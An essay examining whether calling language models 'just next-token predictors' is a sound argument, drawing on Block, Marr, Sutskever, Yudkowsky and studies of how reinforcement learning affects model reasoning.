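In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this kind of argument about AI "the religion of Justaism". Its followers hold that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot, and they infer that an AI takeover is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. Aaronson, who was then working part-time on safety at OpenAI, objects that this confuses the empirical question of whether AI will match people at every task with the philosophical question of whether it will ever truly think. Someone could answer yes to either and no to the other. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation.

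"Justaism" is a taunt that can be used lazily against people who have an argument. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply it only to people who dismiss a model as "just" something simple without specifying which capacity it lacks or showing that the capacity is missing. They exempt experiments that document particular failures, as well as theoretical arguments such as those of John Searle and of Bender and Koller, who explain what is missing and why.

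Hussain and colleagues also discuss another form of the claim, "it's just a machine". The strongest version defines cognition as something only humans have, so no machine could have it. They accept that this is logically valid but consider it unproductive, because researchers on animal cognition learned a good deal by extending words such as "emotion" beyond people. The definition also doesn't help anyone predict what a machine will do, since a ship's autopilot will reach the harbour whether or not we call what it does "navigation".

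In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of denying that a system could model a mental capacity merely because someone can also describe its workings at a lower, less impressive level. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. That description of the piano is accurate, but it gives no reason to deny that the piano produces harmony.

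They also identify what would repair the argument, namely evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of implementing the capacity. It is easy to miss this point and treat every deflationary description as a fallacy. Sometimes the missing premise is available. Take "it's just matrix multiplication" literally, and let the capacity be exclusive-or, which means giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and giving 0 otherwise. A system that only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results computes

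$$f(x, y) = ax + by.$$

With two inputs, matrix multiplication alone can only compute a function of the form $f(x,y) = ax + by$. For exclusive-or, $f(1,0) = 1$ requires $a = 1$, and $f(0,1) = 1$ requires $b = 1$. But then $f(1,1) = 2$, when it should be 0. No other weights work, and adding layers doesn't help, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one. So a system that did nothing but matrix multiplication could not compute exclusive-or, and this "just" argument would be sound.

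The proof doesn't cover transformers, which do more than multiply. A repaired argument needs an accurate description of the system that includes every component that matters, and a proof, or at least good evidence, that systems fitting this description can't do Y.

### Block's table of stored replies

The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason not to infer too much from impressive answers in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view grew out of Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test.

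Block imagines a conversation that lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over.

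The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of it beforehand. He compares it with a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop treating his games as evidence that he is good at chess.

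If Block is right, two systems could respond identically to every input while only one of them is intelligent. The deflationist is right that behaviour alone, even a brilliant answer, doesn't show how a chatbot works. Millière and Buckner take this worry seriously for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote. They point out that its training text probably contained many questions along with their answers, and that neural networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn.

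In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a careful enough behavioural test could reveal this without looking inside the machine, as Block would. The disagreement may matter less than it seems for real systems. A researcher who suspects stored answers will both vary the questions and examine the network, since either could expose them.

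Block's table supports the deflationist less than it may seem to. Block tells us how the table works, so we know that it only retrieves answers. "It predicts the next token" doesn't tell us whether a model retrieves its answers or calculates them. Block also rules out only one kind of processing. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. His table lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which perhaps has to do with applying general principles to new problems, though he admits that he can't say much more about it. So a critic who relies on Block would have to find that a language model's processing lacks this richness, not just that it differs from a person's.

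Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible because an hour's conversation could go in about $10^{1500}$ ways, too many to store. He replies that he is targeting a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. This is a good reply for his purpose, but it doesn't help a critic of existing models, which are far too small to be complete tables.

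A partial table is still possible. Block mentions a machine with a modest store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" like those of ELIZA. A critic could reasonably suspect that a language model works similarly, by storing many passages and using a set of shortcuts to adapt them. Aaronson's *I Had A Dream* satirises the way people ignore the difference between a lookup table and a trained network. In it, a fellow computer scientist tells him that a lookup table of human answers isn't AI, that a bigger table is only more garbage, and that a network trained to predict the next token is the next step in the same series. He tries to object that the number of possible questions grows exponentially, but she talks over him. His objection is a good one, and it separates the network from the tables.

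Block's machine is also a problem for premise 3. It can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour, so if Y means completing such a task, then in principle Y requires only a large enough memory. The machine is meant to show that a system can perform perfectly without being intelligent, so a critic who uses it to argue that a chatbot isn't really thinking has not given a reason to expect the chatbot to fail.

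### Why stop at "predictor"?

"Next-token predictor" is one of several deflationary descriptions of the same machine. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why a deflationist should stop there. The machine handles numbers, which people interpret as tokens, so it would be more deflationary to call it just a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words. One could go further and describe it as switching transistors or moving electrons. If only the lowest-level description were true, "predictor" would be as misleading as "reasoner".

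Their claim that nobody is tempted to call language models mere number crunchers is wrong, since "it's just matrix multiplication" is a common dismissal. But anyone who prefers "predictor" still needs a reason for describing the models in terms of tokens rather than numbers that does not also justify describing them in terms of answers rather than tokens.

Grzankowski and colleagues propose that a thing's function depends on what people designed and optimised it for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children took to playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues found no good evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so on their account it remains a water displacer. A language model counts as a next-token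 predictor rather than a number cruncher because developers adjusted its weights to improve its predictions. But developers then adjust the weights again to make it answer questions and give advice, so by the same standard it is also a question answerer.

This is a good reply to someone who defines the model by its training history, but it shows less about what the model can do. A product can be optimised for a job and still do it badly, and a chatbot could in principle have become a question answerer, in this historical sense, by accumulating shortcuts. The reply also doesn't cover base models.

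Their other argument concerns explanation. Take two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give advice on baking. The first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor advice on whisking eggs. "It predicts the next token" cannot explain the difference because it is true of both models. A deflationist could answer that the difference lies in their training texts. This explains a good deal, but not why one baseball model handles questions missing from its training text better than another model trained on the same text. To explain that, we would need to know what each of them learned.

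Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models learn networks of associations among tokens, which encode the structure of sentences and paragraphs. They compare the purely token-level view to the idea that biologists can consider only genes and ignore how genomes and organisms are organised. The comparison makes their point about levels clear enough, but a deflationist might welcome their positive account, because "complex association networks among tokens" sounds much like premise 2. Whether such a network amounts to more than word association depends on what it represents and how the model uses it, which the phrase doesn't specify.

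Accepting the engineer's description in premise 1 doesn't require dismissing language models. AI researcher Murray Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does, but he finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before.

### Marr's three levels, with a sum

The neuroscientist David Marr gave a standard account, published in 1982, of how different descriptions of one system fit together. He distinguished three levels at which we can explain anything that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how it solves the problem, including what it represents and what steps it takes. The implementation level describes the physical machinery that carries out the steps.

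Take a system that receives "47 + 38 =" and returns "85". At the computational level, it adds two numbers. There are several ways it could do this at the algorithmic level:

- It could add by columns. Seven and eight make 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1, and then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8.
- It could start at 47 and count up 38 times.
- It could look up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

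At the implementation level, each of these algorithms could run on paper, an abacus or a silicon chip. All three algorithms return 85 for "47 + 38 =". If the problem changes to "347 + 238 =", column addition needs one more column, counting takes much longer, and the table has no entry. Their typical errors differ too. If a system returns 75 for 47 + 38, it has probably dropped a carry.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), applies Marr's levels to language models. At the computational level, the system predicts the next token. At the implementation level, it is a transformer that multiplies matrices on parallel hardware. We know both of these, but the algorithmic level remains poorly understood, and Marr's point was that neither of the other levels determines it. Kelly concludes that the usual deflationary description is "true at the wrong explanatory level", and compares it to calling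 a river "just gravity acting on water". Gravity does move the water, but knowing that isn't enough to map the river.

In these terms, premise 1 is a claim at the computational level and premise 2 is a claim at the algorithmic level. The "just" argument moves from the first to the second, which is like concluding that a machine uses a table because it does addition. "It's just matrix multiplication" makes the same jump from the implementation level. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise calls the overemphasis on prediction "a confusion of levels".

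"Predicts the next token" may not be a good description even at the computational level. The next token after "47 + 38 =" is a sum, and the next token after two premises and a "therefore" is a logical conclusion. Predicting tokens across all kinds of text includes these tasks and many others. The description omits them, much as saying that a pupil "writes what the examiner wants" would be accurate but would omit the subjects the pupil has learned, such as algebra and French.

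Marr's framework shows researchers where to look for an answer but doesn't provide one. They might find the equivalent of column addition for some tasks and a lookup table for others.

### When a lower-level explanation debunks a higher-level one

Lower-level explanations do sometimes replace higher-level ones. For example, when we learn that a conjuror had an accomplice, we stop believing that he read our minds. We therefore need to explain how this case differs from the piano example.

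In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, propose two tests for an explanation that is supposed to make talk of a model's mind unnecessary. The explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one requires rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two.

Suppose a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The tutor explained the good results by saying the student understood arithmetic. A new explanation is that the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. The two explanations compete because they attribute the same marks to different sources. The new one debunks the old one because it also accounts for the bad results.

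"The student's neurons fired and moved the hand" also explains the marks, but it is compatible with both of the other explanations, because knowing arithmetic and having memorised the answers both involve neurons. Grzankowski and colleagues think that "it's just doing matrix multiplication" and "it's just predicting the next token" are usually compatible with higher-level explanations in the same way. A critic who disagrees must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds or explain why the levels of explanation conflict in machines but not in people.

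Some philosophers would accept the first option. If the firing of neurons is enough to move the hand, they argue, a belief or desire doesn't help cause the movement. Jerry Fodor wrote that if this were true, practically everything he believed would be false and "it's the end of the world". This is a serious position about causes in general, but it gives no particular reason to be sceptical about language models, since it would mean that nobody has beliefs.

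Deflationists usually appeal to parsimony to show that their explanation is better. If prediction explains the output, there is no need to add beliefs or reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides only between explanations that are otherwise equal, and they argue that the deflationary explanation is worse because it is uninformative. Their example is the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box while she is away, and the child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep track of Sally's false belief. If a model gives the right answer because it can track what people believe, it should also succeed on different stories about mistaken characters. "It predicts the next token" is equally compatible with success and failure on those stories, so it gives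 us no reason to expect one over the other.

A deflationist may object that the "just a predictor" description does predict that the model will fail when someone changes small details of the story. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model matches the surface of the story to similar stories in its training text. I think this is the most useful point in their discussion, because it shows the critic how to make a better argument. Surface matching does compete with belief tracking as an explanation, and experiments can decide between them.

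The difference is easy to put in terms of probability. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the model has a general ability to track beliefs, and $S$ the hypothesis that it matches surfaces. Evidence $E$ changes the odds between them according to

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid S)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(S)}.$$

If $E$ is the fact that the model emits next-token probabilities, it is certain under both hypotheses. The first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds stay where they were. Suppose instead that we write five new stories, and that a model with the general ability would pass each with probability 0.9, while a surface matcher would pass each with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the results on different stories are independent.) If the model passes four of the five, the fraction is

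$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^4 \times \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 11.6,$$

so the odds move towards the general ability by a factor of nearly twelve. If it passes only two, they move towards surface matching by a factor of about 38. The result could favour either side, which is what makes it evidence.

### What the deflationist can still say

Parsimony has a better use than the one above. In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. Millière and Buckner recommend a similar rule for language models. They treat the claim that a model is a Blockhead (philosophers' current name for Block's machine) as a null hypothesis, and ask whether the evidence refutes it. They think it does, but the rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a model does more than retrieval.

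Grzankowski and colleagues start from the opposite default. They think that if something converses coherently and knowledgeably, we have reason to attribute some mental states to it until something defeats that reason. They limit this to states such as beliefs and desires, which on some theories require little more than an internal state with the right content and effects, and are more cautious about experience. So the two groups of philosophers both reject the "just" argument but disagree about who has the burden of proof. For systems trained on human writing, I find the sceptical default safer, because such training first produces the ability to sound like a coherent person. But that default is a null hypothesis, and a critic needs evidence before presenting it as a result.

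It is also not obvious which hypothesis is simpler. The table for two-digit addition has 10,000 entries, while column addition needs 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. If a system correctly adds numbers of any length, column addition is the simpler explanation, even though it credits the system with more ability. Stored answers are the simpler explanation only when the system succeeds on a range of problems small enough to store.

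A stronger deflationist reply about levels is that even if "it predicts the next token" is compatible with reasoning, this compatibility does not show that the model reasons. A description of a piano in terms of hammers and strings is compatible with the piano producing harmony, and also with it being badly out of tune. Pointing out the redescription fallacy removes a bad reason to deny Y but gives no reason to affirm it. Finding a rich internal structure would not settle every question either. Kelly thinks the pattern-matching description is badly inadequate, but still warns that a system with an internal representation of spatial relations may not understand space.

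In the same paper, Block imagines a computer that works out the trajectories of all the elementary particles in your body and uses the result to control a robot, which then behaves exactly as you would. He thinks the computer isn't intelligent, because when you would be doing philosophy, it is computing particle trajectories in order to mimic you. A deflationist could similarly say that a language model isn't doing philosophy but computing what a philosopher would probably write. Many people will not share Block's opinion, because a perfect simulation of your body would reproduce everything your brain does when you think. Even if he is right, the computer gives the same answers you would, so, as with his table, accepting his view gives no reason to expect worse answers.

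Other deflationary arguments avoid the test of competition. Critics who make them say that the mental explanation cannot apply, rather than that it is superfluous, because the model lacks something the mental state requires. Bender and colleagues' argument about communicative intent, for example, relies on the absence of a listener from the training data. Other critics say that pain requires a body. Grzankowski and colleagues call the prospects for such arguments "bleak". They doubt that models always lack what critics say they lack, since training on human preferences might lead a model to represent what its readers want. They also point out that the requirements are disputed. Language models have no bodies, but scientists disagree about whether experience needs one.

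"Bleak" seems too strong to me. A disputed premise may still be true, and someone with good independent grounds for thinking that pain requires a body can reasonably conclude that a chatbot feels none. Unlike the bare "just" argument, this one includes a specific claim about what the chatbot lacks, so others can challenge it.

The critic can also question the assumption, in the calculation about Sally and Anne, that the description leaves the odds unchanged. The bare fact that a model emits next-token probabilities does leave them unchanged, but we also know something about how the model came to do so. If training on text tends to produce surface matchers, then learning that developers trained a model this way should lower our initial odds that it has the general ability. Premise 2 would then be a claim about what such training usually produces rather than a definition, and its truth would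 depend on how the prediction objective shapes a network and which solutions it favours.

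## What the training objective settles about the trained system

A training objective determines which outputs score well. People draw opposite conclusions from it about the trained system, and both rest on faulty inferences. Deflationists argue that guessing the next token is such a simple task that it needs only a shallow mechanism. Some AI researchers argue that predicting text very well requires a model of whatever produced it, so a good predictor must contain one. Calculating the loss on a simple arithmetic problem shows where each inference goes wrong.

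### What the loss pays for a sum

Suppose the training text contains additions such as "4,186 + 2,957 = 7,143", and the answer is equally likely to be any of the 9,000 four-digit numbers. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, where one bit is the cost of giving the right answer a probability of one half. A model that cannot add, and so spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, pays

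$$\log_2 9{,}000 \approx 13.1 \text{ bits}$$

for each sum. A model that calculates the answer and puts all its probability there pays nothing. If the tokenizer splits the answer into several tokens, the losses on the pieces add up to the same total.

A system trained only to predict text can therefore lower its loss by learning to do arithmetic. Memorizing sums would work less well, because most of them would never appear in the training text. About 50 million pairs of whole numbers add up to a four-digit number. If such sums occurred once per million tokens, a training text as long as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would contain 5.9 million of them, which covers at most 12 percent of the pairs.

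But the loss is an average over all tokens. If a sum appears once per million tokens, calculating the answer lowers the average loss by only about 0.000013 bits per token. If commas make up 1 percent of the tokens, raising the probability of each comma from 0.5 to about 0.5005, without making other predictions worse, would lower it about as much. A network with a limited number of weights and a limited amount of training may make thousands of such small improvements and never learn to add.

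The loss also pays for methods that get only part of the answer right:

| Method | Answers still possible | Loss per sum | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among all four-digit numbers | 9,000 | 13.1 bits | 0 |
| Add the last digits only | 900 | 9.8 bits | 0.0000033 bits |
| Also find the first digit by rounding | 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.0000065 bits |
| Add all the digits | 1 | 0 | 0.0000131 bits |

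The third row assumes that rounding always gives the right first digit, which is slightly optimistic. A network that stopped at the third row would achieve half the possible reduction in loss but write plausible, wrong answers like 7,463.

Whether a network reaches the last row depends on its size, how long it trains and how common sums are in its training text. If developers added enough arithmetic to make sums a thousand times as common, the average gain would be a thousand times as large. None of this follows from the objective being next-token prediction.

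### From good prediction to a model of the world

The best-known argument from prediction to understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4 launched. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says he will reveal the criminal's name, which is the next word. Sutskever argues that predicting that word more accurately requires understanding the book better.

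His example has the same structure as the sum. With eight equally likely suspects, guessing gives a loss of three bits on the culprit's name, and following the clues to a certain conclusion reduces that to zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the reduction is 0.00003 bits per token. A reader who ignored the clues could still use knowledge of the genre and pick the least suspicious character. If that reader put half the probability on the culprit, the loss would be one bit, which is already two of the three bits of possible improvement. For a famous novel, a model might also have seen the name in a review. So working out who did it does lower the loss, but a model can get most of that reduction with much less reasoning.

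Sutskever also claims more generally that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that compresses the statistics of text well enough ends up with a representation of the process that produced it. He had some evidence for this from a small network that OpenAI trained, before the first GPT model, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether a review was favourable. Favourable and unfavourable reviews continue differently, so tracking this helped the network predict the next character. He also points out that models trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than blue without ever seeing a colour.

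This is most convincing as a conditional claim that if a network predicts very well across very varied text, it has probably captured a good deal of what the text is about. It does not establish how much a particular network has captured. In the same conversation, Sutskever said that the models' reasoning was not yet at the level of their other capabilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to their usefulness.

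Speaking at Stanford a few weeks later, he relied on the further assumption that biological neurons may not be very different from artificial ones (Stanford eCorner, 2023). If so, a large network that guesses the next word very well may be doing something similar to what people do when they speak. The loss function provides no evidence for this hypothesis about brains. He also called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". This is reasonable as a proposal about how to measure understanding, but as a definition it would make his conclusion true automatically, and a deflationist could reject it.

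Sutskever thinks prediction could even let a model surpass the people who wrote its training text. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it could extrapolate from data about ordinary people. It might, but the pretraining loss only measures how well a model predicts text that somebody wrote, and a model could do that very well yet extrapolate badly to a person who has written nothing.

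### Yudkowsky's predictors

In his 2023 blog post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about how hard next-token prediction is. He disputes the idea that a system trained on human text has no reason to become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The person who made the list could choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to find the factors, which is much harder when the primes are large. Another example is a page that prints the output of a hash function before the text that went into it. A hash function scrambles text and is designed to be almost impossible to reverse. Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an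 experiment to get the results they report in a paper, but a model has to predict those results without running the experiment. People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Someone who could predict all of another person's errors would not have to be as error-prone as that person.

These examples show that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the text. But Yudkowsky also says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. The loss rewards factoring for the same reason it rewards addition, yet he doesn't expect training to produce that ability. So even on his account, we can't conclude that a model has an ability just because it would lower the loss. We also need reason to think that the network can represent the method and that training can find it.

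Readers of the post objected to other steps. One accused Yudkowsky of defending a modest claim, that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, and presenting it as a bolder one about what GPTs are. If so, the post's title infers what the system is from its training objective, just as the deflationist does. Other readers disputed his statement that the task is harder than being a human. They argued that people also face tasks with no ceiling at human ability, such as playing chess or working out the digits of pi, so being human has no fixed difficulty to compare with. His defenders replied that he meant only that human-level ability is not enough for a perfect score, a claim the critics mostly accepted.

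Yudkowsky quotes with approval Sutskever's claim that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causes behind it. Yet Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs thought as humans do, because their task is so different from ours, while Sutskever suggested at Stanford that they might be doing much the same as people. Since the two share a view of the objective but reach opposite conclusions about the mechanism, knowing the objective does little to establish which conclusion is right.

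### Evolution, brains and prediction

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares models with people instead of asking what prediction requires. Alexander describes the human brain as the result of several optimisation processes, one inside another. The outermost is evolution, which selects genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome can't include individual and cultural details such as a person's native language or their mother's face. It could in theory include skills such as walking, but it is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution therefore produced brains that learn from experience, which is a second optimisation process. Alexander says the most powerful form of this learning is predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. In his deliberately simplified example, a child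 learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

The child learns ordinary arithmetic, such as carrying the one. When she does a sum, she isn't considering how the answer might help her have children, and she doesn't feel that she is predicting a sensation. In Alexander's analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution, next-token prediction to predictive coding, and whatever the network has learned to the child's arithmetic. He concludes that "it predicts the next token" describes how a model does a sum no better than "it seeks to reproduce" describes how a child does one. He also cites a study of how Claude anticipates line breaks, in which the network's internal method looks nothing like guessing from word frequencies.

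The argument contains two claims that need different support. The first is that the objective of an optimisation process need not describe how its product works. A single clear case is enough to establish this. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can use his to decide on a vow of celibacy.

The other claim is that people are next-token predictors in any sense that models are, except that people predict sensations. This claim depends on predictive coding, a theory Alexander assumes rather than defends. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's activity and learning it explains. If the theory is wrong, or covers only part of perception, this comparison between brains and models fails. The claim about objectives and products would be unaffected, because it depends only on evolution.

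A deflationist can still say that evolution is too loose a comparison. Evolution acts on genomes, which guide the growth of brains, which then learn for themselves, so the product can easily differ from the objective. Pretraining, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that later do the computing. Alexander concedes that the comparison with reproduction mixes up two levels, and that learning during life would be a closer comparison. But even direct adjustment doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns, since networks that stop at different rows of the table for sums would all be products of the same objective.

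Alexander's reasoning also applies to shallow systems. The eight-row program that writes about cats and mice has the same objective as a large model, yet it only consults word counts. The comparison with evolution therefore shows that a mechanism can differ from its objective, but not that a particular mechanism does. Alexander's claim that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model" needs separate evidence.

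Brains and language models also differ in ways that may matter more than the resemblance. One difference is the amount of data. Sutskever told Huang that a person hears about one or perhaps two billion words in a lifetime. Olmo 3's training text is thousands of times as long. In a later interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that AIs make. He thinks that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He also saw similarities between pretraining and both childhood and evolution, but big differences too. Sutskever has done as much as anyone to promote the idea that prediction leads to understanding, yet his remarks suggest that similar objectives can produce learners of very different quality.

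Another difference is that people act. A child who expects a cup to fall can push it off the table and find out. During pretraining, nothing the model predicts affects the text that comes next, so it gets no results from interventions of its own, only descriptions of other people's. People also have bodies to look after and emotions that help them choose. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever thinks evolution built in something here that text may or may not supply. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that prediction leaves out people's motives for saying something and how they evaluate a sentence before they say it.

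None of these differences makes it valid to infer "it can't think" from "it predicts", but they do limit what the comparison with brains can prove. If the same description fits a person and a language model, it can't explain why one would think and the other wouldn't, but it also gives no reason to believe that both do. A person and a stone both fall when dropped, and that is no evidence that the stone thinks. Another reader of the blog says the post set out to show only that predicting doesn't rule out thinking, since a model might still lack intelligence, consciousness or a world model for some other reason.

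### Whether a chatbot is still a next-token predictor

The discussion so far concerns pretraining, but chatbots are trained further afterwards. On the account that Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate with Play-Doh and WD-40, this further training can change the system's function. If people used clever prompts to get advice from a base model, the model would be like WD-40, with a new use but no new function. A chatbot that developers have optimised to give advice is like Play-Doh, and giving advice is part of its function.

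A chatbot still outputs a probability for each token, but the probabilities no longer mean what they did in the base model. When a base model gives "boiled" a probability of 0.2 after "The kettle", that is a forecast of how texts like this one continue, and we can check it against real texts. After reinforcement learning, there may be no texts to check it against. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained version consistently begins its answers "Alright, I have this problem", which nobody would predict from reading mathematics on the web. The model gives the phrase a high probability because answers that began this way earned more reward during training, so the probability is a prediction only in a loose sense.

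But a change of function doesn't have to involve a new ability. Play-Doh is much the same material as the wallpaper cleaner it was first sold as. So we also need to know how much reinforcement learning adds to what the model learned in pretraining.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, provides the most striking evidence that reinforcement learning adds a lot. The researchers started from a base model and gave it no examples of worked reasoning to imitate. They had it write 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, and rewarded answers that were correct and put the reasoning and the result between the required tags. Training took 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or more than five million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Taking the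 most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent.

The answers also became much longer, and the model, called R1-Zero, began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it started using "wait" far more often. In one answer it interrupts a derivation with "an aha moment" and goes back to the first step. The researchers present this as the model developing its own strategies, because the reward did not specify checking or starting again. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. When the researchers later added a reward for sticking to one language, performance fell slightly. One would expect this from an objective that rewards correct answers whether or not a person would write them that way.

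The aha moment is weaker evidence than the rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, because a model that writes "wait" may be reconsidering or may have picked up a phrase that tends to occur in successful answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the written reasoning helps to cause that answer or can be checked by someone else.

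### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The base model started at 15.6 percent, so it could already solve some of the problems some of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot solve at all. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, which can be high for large $k$ even when $p$ is small.

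Take two problems and some invented success rates:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| After reinforcement learning, 1 attempt | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful, yet there are fewer problems it can ever solve.

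Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models with between 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent with one attempt, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell. Each base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

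The base models do not seem to have been just guessing. Guessing could have produced many correct answers on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for problems that the models rarely got right. They could judge six of the hardest AIME problems, and the base model had produced at least one sound derivation for five of them. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since it is very hard to pass a set of test cases by luck.

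The paper also tested distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This counts against the assumption that reinforcement learning is where models get beyond next-token prediction, because distillation uses the next-token loss, and here it extended the range of problems the model could solve when reinforcement learning did not.

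Ordinary reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's range because it can reinforce only the responses that the model produces. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it with natural selection. A model tries responses more or less at random, and successful ones become more likely, as successful variants spread through a population. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if every attempt at a problem fails, training has nothing to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a correct one. The proposed remedy is a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones.

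*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model by improving the small steps from which long solutions are built. A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It then completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model succeeds in

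$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

or about one attempt in eight. Every step was already within the base model's ability, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the proof. Whether to call this a new ability or a sharper old one is partly a choice of words.

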